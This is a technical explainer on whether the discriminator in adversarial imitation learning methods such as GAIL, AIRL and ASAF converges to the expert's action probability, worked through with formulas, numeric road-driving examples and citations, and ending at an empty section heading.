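# Does a discriminator in adversarial imitation learning converge to the expert's probability?

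## How the discriminator is trained, and what "the expert's probability" can mean

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Adversarial imitation learning is a branch of this family that trains two models together, a learner that attempts the task and a discriminator that classifies behaviour. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample of behaviour came from the expert rather than from the learner. The learner's reward is computed from that estimate, so behaviour that resembles the expert's earns a higher reward.

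The usual argument for the method is that training brings the discriminator to a known ratio of probabilities, and that a learner that maximises the resulting reward ends up behaving like the expert. This is summarised as the claim that the discriminator converges to the expert's probability. Both "converges" and "the expert's probability" can mean several things, so whether this is true depends on which meanings are intended.

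### Why copying actions is not enough

The vocabulary comes from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is what the driver does next. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstration" to mean a record of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. A demonstration need not include any reward, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a program improves its policy by trial and error using a supplied reward.

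The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. But each action helps determine the next state, so a cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb arrives somewhere the expert never went, has no examples for that position, and may drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a policy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25, half of the worst possible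 total. If errors had no effect on later states, the extra loss would be about 0.5.

How much errors compound depends on the setting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error with task length, even if it can query the expert during training. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks on which smooth, deterministic policies learned from demonstrations alone suffer errors exponential in task length, even though the system itself damps small disturbances. It also cites work showing that with discrete actions and a suitable loss, the dependence on length can disappear. Cloning therefore risks compounding errors but does not always produce them, and the exponential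 result does not cover a learner that can practise in the environment.

Adversarial imitation adds practice. The learner acts and gets a reward in the states its own actions lead to, without further help from the expert. For this to work, the reward has to compare the states each policy visits as well as the actions it takes there.

### The occupancy measure

The quantity that combines the two is the occupancy measure: how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

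ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, counting from zero. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced the method now called GAIL, leave out the factor 1 − γ. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, include it, which makes the values sum to 1 so that they form a probability distribution.

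A road with two states, lane and verge, is enough to compute one. The car starts in the lane. There it can keep straight, which leaves it in the lane, or swerve, which puts it on the verge. Once on the verge, both policies always steer back. The expert swerves 10% of the time, perhaps to miss potholes, and the learner swerves 50% of the time. Let q be the probability of swerving and x the discounted share of time in the lane. The first step contributes 1 − γ. Every later visit to the lane comes either from the lane without a swerve or from the verge, so

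x = (1 − γ) + γ[(1 − q)x + (1 − x)], which gives x = 1/(1 + γq).

With γ = 0.9, the expert spends 0.917 of its discounted time in the lane and the learner spends 0.690. Multiplying the share of time in each state by the action probabilities there gives the occupancy measure. For the expert, this is 0.917 × 0.9 = 0.826 for keeping straight in the lane, 0.092 for swerving, and the remaining 0.083 for steering back from the verge.

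Dividing 0.826 by the lane's total of 0.917 reverses the calculation and gives the expert's 90% chance of keeping straight. Ho and Ermon rely on this one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure also reproduces the expert's policy, at least in every state the expert reaches. However, *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that work without recorded actions, warns that matching state frequencies alone does not in general ensure similar behaviour.

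### Log loss and a stochastic gradient step

The discriminator's output, D(s, a), is a number between 0 and 1. Training usually penalizes wrong outputs with the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The penalty is −log D(s, a) for a sample from the expert and −log(1 − D(s, a)) for a sample from the learner. With natural logarithms, the penalty on an expert sample is 0.11 for an output of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. The penalty grows without limit as the output approaches the wrong label.

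Gradient descent lowers the average loss by moving the network's weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. The stochastic version estimates that direction from a small random batch of samples. Suppose the network produces a score z for some pair and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the log loss with respect to z is D − 1 for an expert sample and D for a learner sample. If each step changed z directly, a step of size 0.1 on an expert sample would raise z from 0 to 0.05 and D from 0.5 to about 0.512. A step on a learner sample of the same pair would then lower z to just below 0. Real networks use the same weights for all pairs, so a step for one pair also changes the output for others.

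Each such step takes little computation and is correct on average, but any single step can increase the true loss. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) notes that the procedure is therefore not strictly a descent method. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro originated it and, according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), proposed it as a Markov chain, a random process whose next position depends only on the present one.

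GAIL uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that Kingma and Ba (2014) designed for noisy gradients. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The length of each move therefore hardly depends on the gradient's scale and stays roughly within a chosen step size, 0.001 by default. Kingma and Ba's convergence analysis assumes convex costs, which are bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and they state that it does not apply to non-convex problems. Training a neural network is generally a non-convex problem.

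### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon start with a fixed set of expert trajectories and two randomly initialized networks, a policy and a discriminator. They then repeat three steps.

1. Run the learner's current policy in the environment and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Take one Adam step on the discriminator's weights, using the log loss averaged over the learner's new samples and over the expert's recordings.
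3. Score the learner's samples with the updated discriminator, and take one constrained step on the policy's weights to raise the total reward that follows each action.

The constraint in step 3 comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). Their method improves an estimate of the expected reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over visited states. Ho and Ermon want the constraint because the gradient is noisy and a large step could ruin the policy. The method's theory guarantees steady improvement when the reward is fixed and the calculations are exact, but in GAIL the reward changes every round.

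In Ho and Ermon's setup, the discriminator is trained to give high outputs for the learner and low outputs for the expert, and the learner minimises a cost of log D. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that most modern code does the reverse, with 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner. Under the modern convention, the same rule becomes a reward of −log(1 − D), which rises as the output approaches 1. Using the original cost in modern code without this conversion would reward the learner for being easy to tell apart from the expert.

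The two descriptions also weight the samples differently. Ho and Ermon average the expert's loss and the learner's loss separately and add them, so each side carries half the weight however many samples it has. Santana pools all the samples, so with 1,000 expert pairs and 4,000 learner pairs, the expert's share of the total weight, called the mixing weight α below, is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Santana also makes several passes over the pool in small batches, so the discriminator takes many steps per round, while Ho and Ermon's takes one.

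The alternation goes back to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images or other data and a discriminator compares them with real examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, decided against training the discriminator to completion before each generator update because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. They expected a few discriminator steps per generator update to keep the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough, and they used a single step in their experiments.

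### Three readings of "the expert's probability"

The two policies on the road show how much the possible meanings differ. The last column of the table applies when half of all samples come from each policy, drawn according to its occupancy measure.

| State and action | Probability that the expert takes this action in this state | Expert's frequency | Learner's frequency | Probability that a sample came from the expert |
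|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, keep straight | 0.90 | 0.826 | 0.345 | 0.71 |
| Lane, swerve | 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.345 | 0.21 |
| Verge, steer back | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.21 |

Behavioural cloning estimates the action probability. The expert's frequency is its occupancy measure. The discriminator's training labels record only which policy each sample came from, so its output estimates the last column, the probability that a given sample came from the expert. An entry in that column can be checked by counting. Among 10,000 samples from each policy, about 826 expert samples and 3,103 learner samples show a car steering back from the verge, so about 21% of the samples showing this came from the expert.

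The discriminator gives both swerving and steering back 0.21, although the expert seldom swerves and always steers back. The low value for steering back is correct because the learner is on the verge far too often, and a low reward there discourages it from being there. A comparison of actions alone would miss this. But 0.21 is far from the expert's probability of steering back, which is 1.

The source probability also depends on the mixing weight and the learner's policy, even though changing either leaves the expert's action probabilities and frequencies the same. For example, a mixing weight of 0.2 lowers the source probability for keeping straight from 0.71 to 0.37.

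*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) describes the discriminator as distinguishing the agent's actions from the teacher's, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also write of telling actions apart. Either description could suggest that the discriminator estimates how likely an action is to be the expert's, given the state. That would be accurate if the expert and learner visited states equally often, but early in training they usually do not. Goodfellow and colleagues more exactly define D(x) as the probability that x came from the data rather than from the generator.

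### Three senses of "converges"

When the learner is held fixed, the discriminator has an ordinary classification problem, and it converges if its output approaches D*, the function with the lowest expected log loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derive D* exactly by minimising over every possible function. Their derivation does not show whether gradient steps on a network of finite size reach D*.

Once the learner is also updated, convergence can mean that its occupancy measure approaches the expert's. Goodfellow and colleagues prove the corresponding result for generated data, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that each update improves the generator's distribution directly instead of through network weights. GAIL's single Adam step does not ensure that the discriminator reaches its optimum, and its policy step updates network weights. If the learner came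 to swerve exactly as often as the expert, every entry in the table's last column would be 0.5, and the discriminator's output would no longer contain any information about what the expert prefers.

People also say that training has converged when the weights of both networks stop changing. Ho and Ermon aim for a saddle point, where neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve its own objective by changing alone. The weights may stop changing at a point that isn't a saddle point, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that using a network introduces multiple critical points, where the gradient vanishes. They point to good results in practice but concede that guarantees are lacking. Weights that keep changing don't prove that training has failed, since different weights can represent the same function. Chirra and colleagues report that researchers often consider adversarial imitation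 unstable, and attribute this to the competition between the two objectives.

The question has two parts. The first is whether, for a fixed expert, learner and mixing weight, stochastic gradient training brings D(s, a) to the probability that a sample of that pair came from the expert, and how close it gets with a limited network and a limited set of recordings. The second is whether, when the learner changes every step or every few steps, the discriminator tracks the changing probability, the learner's occupancy measure approaches the expert's, and the network weights converge.

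## What a perfectly trained discriminator outputs

If the learner stays fixed, a short formula gives the discriminator with the lowest expected log loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the formula for an equal mix of expert and learner samples. The same proof works for any mix, but it relies on conditions that real training may not meet.

### The formula and its proof

Write x for a state-action pair, p_E(x) for how often the expert produces it (its occupancy measure) and p_L(x) for how often the learner does. If a share α of the discriminator's samples comes from the expert, the pair x contributes

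−α p_E(x) log D(x) − (1 − α) p_L(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the expected loss, and the total is the sum of these contributions over all pairs. Suppose D can take any value at one pair regardless of its values elsewhere. Minimising the sum then means minimising each contribution separately. Let a = α p_E(x), b = (1 − α) p_L(x) and y = D(x). The contribution −a log y − b log(1 − y) has the derivative −a/y + b/(1 − y), which is zero only at y = a/(a + b). The second derivative, a/y² + b/(1 − y)², is positive, so this point is the minimum, and

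D*(x) = α p_E(x) / (α p_E(x) + (1 − α) p_L(x)).

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the chance of drawing an expert sample that shows x, and the denominator is the chance of drawing any sample that shows x.

Rearranging the formula gives the density ratio:

p_E(x) / p_L(x) = ((1 − α)/α) · D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)).

The same relation is simpler when written for z, the score the network computes before the sigmoid. At the optimum, z = log(p_E/p_L) + log(α/(1 − α)). With equal weights the last term is zero, so Chirra and colleagues can treat the optimal discriminator's score as the log density ratio. D* depends on the expert's frequency only through this ratio, so recovering that frequency from the output also requires knowing the learner's frequency.

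Goodfellow and colleagues' result implies that, with equal weights, the perfect discriminator D* still has an average loss of log 2 (about 0.69) minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. For the two drivers on the road with the verge, this loss is about 0.57.

### What the proof requires

The proof chooses D's value at each pair separately. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit in its version, where the discriminator has infinite capacity and works as a look-up table with one entry per possible sample. A network shares weights across pairs, so it may not be able to fit every one. The proof also uses the true frequencies p_E and p_L, which could be known exactly only with unlimited data.

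This result also requires exact minimisation, because a nearly minimal loss does not ensure a nearly correct output at every pair. Suppose a certain pair makes up one in a thousand samples, and D* there is 0.75. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for this pair and is perfect elsewhere has an average loss only 0.00013 above the minimum. That difference is too small to notice when monitoring the loss, but the density ratio computed for this pair would be 1 instead of 3.

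The last requirement is to have samples wherever the discriminator's output matters. If neither policy ever produces x, then a and b are both zero and any output gives the same loss. Goodfellow and colleagues say that D need not be defined there. If only the expert produces x, D* is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. If only the learner produces x, D* and the ratio are both 0. *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2015) avoids these cases by assuming that every distribution gives every sample a positive probability. Recordings of a skilled driver who never leaves the lane would not satisfy this assumption.

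### One action, several outputs

Suppose that in some state the expert takes an action with probability 0.6 and the learner takes it with probability 0.2. If both visit the state equally often, the visit frequencies cancel in the formula, and with α = 0.5 the discriminator outputs 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The table shows how this output changes with the mixing weight and the visit frequencies.

| Expert's share of time in the state | Learner's share | α | D* for the action |
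|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the learner's | equal to the expert's | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| equal to the learner's | equal to the expert's | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 3/7, about 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

When the expert and the learner visit the state at different rates, the expert's frequency for the state-action pair is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 and the learner's is 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016. The output then falls below one half, even though the expert is three times as likely as the learner to take the action in that state. None of the four outputs equals the expert's probability of 0.6. Once the learner matches the expert everywhere, D* equals α for every pair.

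### How the mixing weight changes the reward

Changing α from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers every optimal score by log 9, about 2.2. Anyone who knows α can remove this shift exactly by subtracting log(α/(1 − α)) from the score. Code that computes the reward directly from D does not remove the shift. Chirra and colleagues list four common rewards as functions of the log density ratio: GAIL's −log(1 − D); log D; the reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is the score itself; and the reward of a method called FAIRL, which is the negative of the score times its exponential. The next table applies each to the action above, with equal visits.

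| Reward | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| log D | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D) | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| FAIRL: −z · eᶻ | −3.30 | 0.37 |

Two of the four rewards change sign between the columns, even though the expert and learner behave identically in both. AIRL's reward changes by the same amount at every step, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length. But if the learner can end an episode, negative rewards give it a reason to end early. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this effect caused the poor scores of AIRL and the log D reward on a set of small arcade-style games, though their analysis starts from the uncorrupted ratio.

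*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that when other recordings vastly outnumber expert ones, the trained discriminator tends to develop a biased decision boundary. Part of that bias follows from the formula. At α = 0.1, D* exceeds one half only for pairs that the expert produces more than nine times as often as the other source. Subtracting the constant, or weighting the two classes equally in the loss, removes this part of the bias, but the ratio is still poorly estimated when there are few expert samples.

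### Expert behaviour among the learner's samples

So far each label has matched the behaviour behind it. Now suppose that a share λ of the samples labelled "learner" is really expert behaviour and that the rest has the distribution p_N. With α = 0.5,

D* = p_E / (p_E + λ p_E + (1 − λ) p_N) ≤ 1/(1 + λ).

The output reaches the ceiling 1/(1 + λ) only where p_N is zero, which means only for behaviour unique to the expert. The ceiling is 0.8 when a quarter of the learner's samples are expert behaviour, and 0.67 when half are. In the example with equal visits, if the action has probability 0.2 under p_N and λ is 0.25, its probability in the pool is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3, and D* falls from 0.75 to 0.67. This is the correct source probability for the pool on which the discriminator trained.

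*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that this happens in ordinary training as the learner improves. Early on, any successful episode must be a demonstration. Later the learner succeeds too, but its successes are still labeled negative. To keep separating the classes, the discriminator has to use features of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task, and a successful episode may get as low a reward as a failed one. With unlimited data, a perfect learner would share those features, and D* would be 0.5 everywhere, so the overfitting in this argument comes from the fixed, finite set of recordings. The argument still correctly distinguishes how good an episode is from how likely it is to be a demonstration, which users may confuse.

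*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) proposes to stop treating the learner's samples as negative examples and to treat them as unlabelled ones. Its starting point is that an improving learner produces a mixture of good and bad behaviour. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) applies the idea to a fixed pool of recordings of mixed quality. If the pool has the distribution p_U = λ p_E + (1 − λ) p_N, then subtracting λ p_E from p_U leaves the non-expert part, even though nobody has labelled it. The loss becomes

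λ · E[−log D] over expert samples
+ E[−log(1 − D)] over the pool
− λ · E[−log(1 − D)] over expert samples.

This loss is smallest when D = λ p_E/p_U, the probability that a sample *from the pool* is expert behaviour. For the mixture above, this is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

This correction needs the right λ, which the 2022 method sets by hand. In the example, a λ of 0.4 instead of 0.25 would raise the output from 0.5 to 0.8. A λ above 0.5 would subtract more expert behaviour than the pool contains, and the loss would then fall without limit as D approached 1.

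The same method also feeds log π(a|s), computed from the policy in training, into the discriminator. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that this removes the guarantee that the discriminator estimates the state-action distribution. For a fixed policy, log π is a function of the state and action, so adding it does not change the discriminator's optimal output at any state-action pair. The objection therefore applies while the policy and the discriminator train together. The 2023 paper's method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert data from the union of the expert and supplementary data, then converts its output into a density ratio. Deliberately including expert data in the union bounds this ratio. If expert data make up a share λ of the union, the ratio cannot exceed 1/λ, whereas the ratio against the supplementary data alone could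 be infinite.

### Estimating the share

λ is hard to estimate because the same samples can fit several values. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the learner's distribution is a mixture of an expert part and a non-expert part, with proportions that depend on the policy. In the example, the learner takes the action 20% of the time. A policy that behaved like the expert a third of the time, and otherwise never took the action, would also take it 20% of the time, because 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. With λ = 1/3, the ceiling 1/(1 + λ) is 0.75, the D* calculated earlier. The learner's samples are equally consistent with no expert behaviour at all, so estimating λ requires a further assumption about what non-expert behaviour looks like.

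Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, get some of the missing information from an annotator who compares demonstrations in pairs. The pool contains an unknown mix, with a share λ from the expert. If one member of a pair is from the expert and the other is not, the annotator puts the expert's into a "better" set and the other into a "worse" set. If both are of the same kind, the annotator cannot tell them apart, and they go into the two sets at random. The better set then contains a share 2λ − λ² of expert demonstrations and the worse set a share λ². That makes two equations in two unknown distributions, and solving them gives

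p_E = ((1 + λ)/2λ) · p_better − ((1 − λ)/2λ) · p_worse.

With λ = 0.5, the better set is 75% expert and the worse set is 25% expert. Suppose the expert takes an action with probability 0.6, the others take it with probability 0.2, and all of them visit the state equally often. The action then appears with probability 0.5 in the better set and 0.3 in the worse one, and the formula gives 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Using λ = 0.4 by mistake gives 0.65. When λ is small, both coefficients are large (5.5 and 4.5 at λ = 0.1), so the formula magnifies sampling errors in the two sets.

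Cai and colleagues note that subtracting one set of samples from another also encourages overfitting, so they rearrange the equation to make every term positive. The discriminator then compares the better set with a blend of the learner's samples and the worse set, in the proportions 2λ/(1 + λ) and (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The two sides match exactly when the learner matches the expert.

If λ is unknown, Cai and colleagues estimate it by mixture proportion estimation. The better set is a mixture of the worse set and pure expert behaviour, in which the worse set has weight β = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The technique estimates β as the largest multiple of the worse distribution that can be subtracted from the better one without making any frequency negative. This is hard to do directly in high dimensions, so they repeat the following steps.

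1. Train a classifier to separate the better set from the worse set.
2. Replace each sample by its classifier score, a single number, and estimate β from the two sets of scores.
3. Convert β into an estimate of λ.
4. Keep the highest-scoring part of the better set and the lowest-scoring part of the worse set, in the proportions that the new λ implies, and train the classifier again.

The answer is correct only if the expert and non-expert distributions are mutually irreducible, meaning neither contains any share of the other. Roughly, each must include some behaviour that the other lacks. The two-action example violates this, since the non-expert distribution can contain a third of the expert's. In that example, the largest multiple is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 instead of the true 0.33, and the estimate of λ is 1/6 instead of 1/2. Putting 1/6 into the formula for p_E gives an estimated expert that always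 takes the action.

Estimates from finite samples are also biased, because the available estimators tend to overestimate β and so underestimate λ. Estimating how much of the better set the worse set contains overestimates λ instead, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the error was large when expert data were scarce. Cai and colleagues chose the method that underestimates λ, which stayed close to the true value there. When 10% of the HalfCheetah pool was expert demonstrations, GAIL trained on the better set alone reached a return (total reward) of 862. The corrected method reached 923 with the true λ and 893 with an estimated one, while GAIL trained only on expert data reached 1,195. At 50%, GAIL reached 834 on the better set and 1,179 on expert data alone, and the corrected method reached 1,176 with the true λ and 1,171 with an estimated one. The correction recovered nearly all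 of the loss at 50% but much less at 10%. These returns measure the learner's performance, and only indirectly whether the discriminator's ratio was right.

### Replay buffers

Many implementations also mix the learner's samples by drawing them from a replay buffer, which stores what the learner did earlier in training so that fewer new trials are needed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) trains GAIL's discriminator on such a buffer. The learner class then consists of samples from all past policies, and p_L in the formula for D* becomes the mixture of those policies' distributions, p_R.

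Suppose the learner has just reached the expert's probability of 0.6, but three quarters of the buffer dates from when the learner's probability was 0.2, with equal visits throughout. The action then has probability 0.3 in the buffer, and D* is 0.67 instead of 0.5, so the reward still pushes the learner to take the action more often. If old samples made up half of the buffer, the learner would have to take the action every time to bring the buffer's average up to 0.6. The bias fades once the learner settles and new samples replace the old ones.

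Multiplying each buffer sample's loss by p_L/p_R would restore the original target. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives this weight, then omits it because the method worked well without it. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) also includes the weight in its objective but drops it in practice. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls the omission a fundamental problem, because nothing guarantees successful imitation when the buffer's distribution is far from the current policy's. These positions are compatible, since omitting the weight changes what D* estimates but was often harmless in the tasks tried.

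*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) instead adds buffer samples to both the expert and learner sides of its objective, where they make up 10% of each side. Because both sides contain the same added samples, they still match when the learner equals the expert. Cai and colleagues' blend with the worse set uses the same principle.

### Filling in the learner's probability

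D* gives only a ratio, but the learner is a network that can compute its own action probabilities. A discriminator with those probabilities built in only has to learn the expert's term in the ratio.

The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen published in 2010. This method fits a model p_m to data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise with a known distribution p_g. As Goodfellow explains, the classifier has the fixed form p_m(x)/(p_m(x) + p_g(x)), and training adjusts only p_m. Since D* with equal weights is p_data/(p_data + p_g), the loss is lowest when p_m equals p_data. In the example with equal visits, the learner's probability of 0.2 replaces p_g. Solving 0.75 = p_m/(p_m + 0.2) gives p_m = 0.6, the expert's action probability.

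In theory, any noise that covers the data works. But Goodfellow notes that in practice, unstructured noise is too easy to distinguish from data, and models trained against it often underfit badly. The same problem arises when a discriminator is trained against an untrained learner, whose behavior is too easy to distinguish from the expert's.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, brought this form to imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward or cost that an expert's behaviour serves. They use a version in which the expert follows a trajectory τ, a complete record of states and actions, with a probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c is an unknown cost. Their discriminator is

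D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)), with p̃(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z,

where q(τ) is the learner's known trajectory probability and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In code, this means subtracting log q(τ) from the discriminator's score before the sigmoid. D is optimal when p̃ equals the expert's trajectory probability, whatever the learner does. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training much more stable. They also cover learners that reuse old samples: q should then be the combined density of the past policies that produced them, which would remove the replay bias described above.

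### The state frequencies hidden in AIRL

Finn and colleagues offered a theoretical argument without experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the trajectory version and found that it learned poorly, which they attribute to high variance and overfitting. With 50 demonstrations on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it reached a return of 461, against 1,538 for the expert. Their own method, AIRL, applies the same form to single state-action pairs:

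D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π_L(a|s)),

where π_L is the learner's policy and f is a trainable function. AIRL reached 1,239 on Ant.

Fu and colleagues state that at the optimum exp f equals the expert's action probability. Their proof looks only at the point where the learner already equals the expert. There D is 0.5 for every pair, so exp f must equal π_L, which at that point is also π_E. For any other learner the result is different, because the formula for D* compares frequencies of pairs while the formula for AIRL's D contains only an action probability. Write d_E(s) and d_L(s) for how often the expert and learner visit state s. With equal weights, the odds D/(1 − D) must satisfy

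exp f(s, a) / π_L(a|s) = d_E(s) π_E(a|s) / (d_L(s) π_L(a|s)).

The learner's action probability cancels, leaving

exp f(s, a) = π_E(a|s) · d_E(s)/d_L(s).

Barde and colleagues prove this. With visit frequencies of 0.02 for the expert and 0.08 for the learner, exp f is 0.6 × 0.02/0.08 = 0.15. A perfectly trained AIRL discriminator therefore outputs 0.15/(0.15 + 0.2) = 3/7, the correct probability that the sample came from the expert. But exp f itself is four times too low to be the expert's action probability, which is 0.6. If the mixing weight α were not 0.5, exp f would also be multiplied by α/(1 − α).

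The same condition appears in Fu and colleagues' argument that training AIRL's discriminator follows the gradient of inverse reinforcement learning. The two gradients agree when the learner already maximises the objective that the current f defines. The claim about exp f therefore describes the end of successful training. Fu and colleagues checked it there in small, randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. In these, f came to resemble the expert's advantage function (how much better each action is than the policy's average), which in their model equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

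A simple calculation removes the extra factor before the learner has converged. The ratio d_E(s)/d_L(s) is the same for every action in a state, and the expert's action probabilities sum to 1, so summing exp f over all the actions gives d_E(s)/d_L(s). Dividing exp f by this sum gives π_E. In the example, the remaining actions have a combined exp f of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the sum is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Barde and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, but the sum is intractable for continuous actions. With discrete actions, the algorithm worked on small tasks with a handful of input numbers but failed on the game Pommerman, which has 960. They suspect that the sum is hard to learn because it requires samples of several different actions in each state.

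### Why whole trajectories avoid the problem

The probability of a trajectory under a policy is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the first state, the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. The environment treats the expert and learner alike, so dividing one trajectory probability by the other cancels everything except the actions:

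P_E(τ)/P_L(τ) = ∏ₜ π_E(aₜ|sₜ)/π_L(aₜ|sₜ).

A state's visit frequency does not cancel in this way because it sums the probabilities of all the histories that lead to that state, and those probabilities differ between policies.

Suppose the state in the example can be reached only through one earlier action, which the expert takes 2% of the time and the learner 8%. For a trajectory with both actions, the expert's probability is proportional to 0.02 × 0.6 and the learner's to 0.08 × 0.2. With equal weights, D* is again 3/7. But the trajectory contains the earlier choice, so the discriminator can attribute the factor 0.02/0.08 to that choice and keep 0.6 for the later action. AIRL's discriminator receives only the later pair, so f has to account for the whole difference.

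Barde and colleagues build on this in adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF). Their discriminator contains a trainable policy π̃ in place of a cost:

D(τ) = ∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / (∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + ∏ₜ π_L(aₜ|sₜ)).

They prove that at the optimum π̃ gives every trajectory the same product of action probabilities as the expert, whichever learner supplied the comparison samples. Training the discriminator perfectly would therefore produce a policy that imitates the expert, without reinforcement learning. In practice, they train the discriminator for a few passes over the data, copy π̃ into the learner, collect new trajectories and repeat.

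The proof requires the conditions of the original formula and a policy class that includes the expert. The cancellation also requires the expert and learner to act in the same environment. If the expert drove a real car and the learner drives a simulated one, the next-state probabilities differ and do not cancel in the ratio.

Goodfellow showed that if one copies the model into the noise source after every gradient step, the expected gradient of noise-contrastive estimation is half that of maximum likelihood. For policies, maximum likelihood on the demonstrations is behavioural cloning, so the first step after each copy in ASAF points, on average, in the same direction as a cloning step. Only the later steps of a round, when π̃ has moved away from the learner, make real use of the learner's samples.

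The loss can provide almost no gradient on long trajectories, because a trajectory's score is a sum over all its steps. If the expert's log probability exceeds the learner's by an average of 0.05 per step, the score after 1,000 steps is 50, and D differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². Barde and colleagues found that full trajectories hindered ASAF on simulated robots, whose episodes are long or vary in length, and that shorter windows worked better. Their shortest version, ASAF-1, uses single steps.

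Cutting trajectories into windows makes the output depend on state frequencies again. Barde and colleagues acknowledge that ASAF-1 assumes the expert and learner visit states equally often, which is false until the learner has recovered the expert's policy. The error differs from AIRL's because π̃ has to sum to 1 in each state. Suppose the example's state offers two actions, and the expert's visit frequency is 0.02 and the learner's is 0.08. Minimising ASAF-1's loss then gives the example's action a probability of about 0.88, while AIRL's exp f is 0.15 and the expert's probability is 0.6. The learner produces most of the samples in this state, so lower discriminator outputs for both actions would reduce the loss. But π̃ can't fall for both, and the loss drops most if it falls for the action the learner takes 80% of the time, which raises the other action's probability.

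ASAF-1 nevertheless performed well across the simulated robots. On Ant, Barde and colleagues gave it five sets of demonstrations from experts of different skill, with returns from about 1,000 to 5,000, and the learner's return came close to that of each demonstrator. This is evidence that ASAF-1 imitates the expert it observes instead of just finding high rewards. Comparing returns does not test the action probabilities in each state, where the 0.88 would show up.

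## Convergence proofs and the assumptions they rest on

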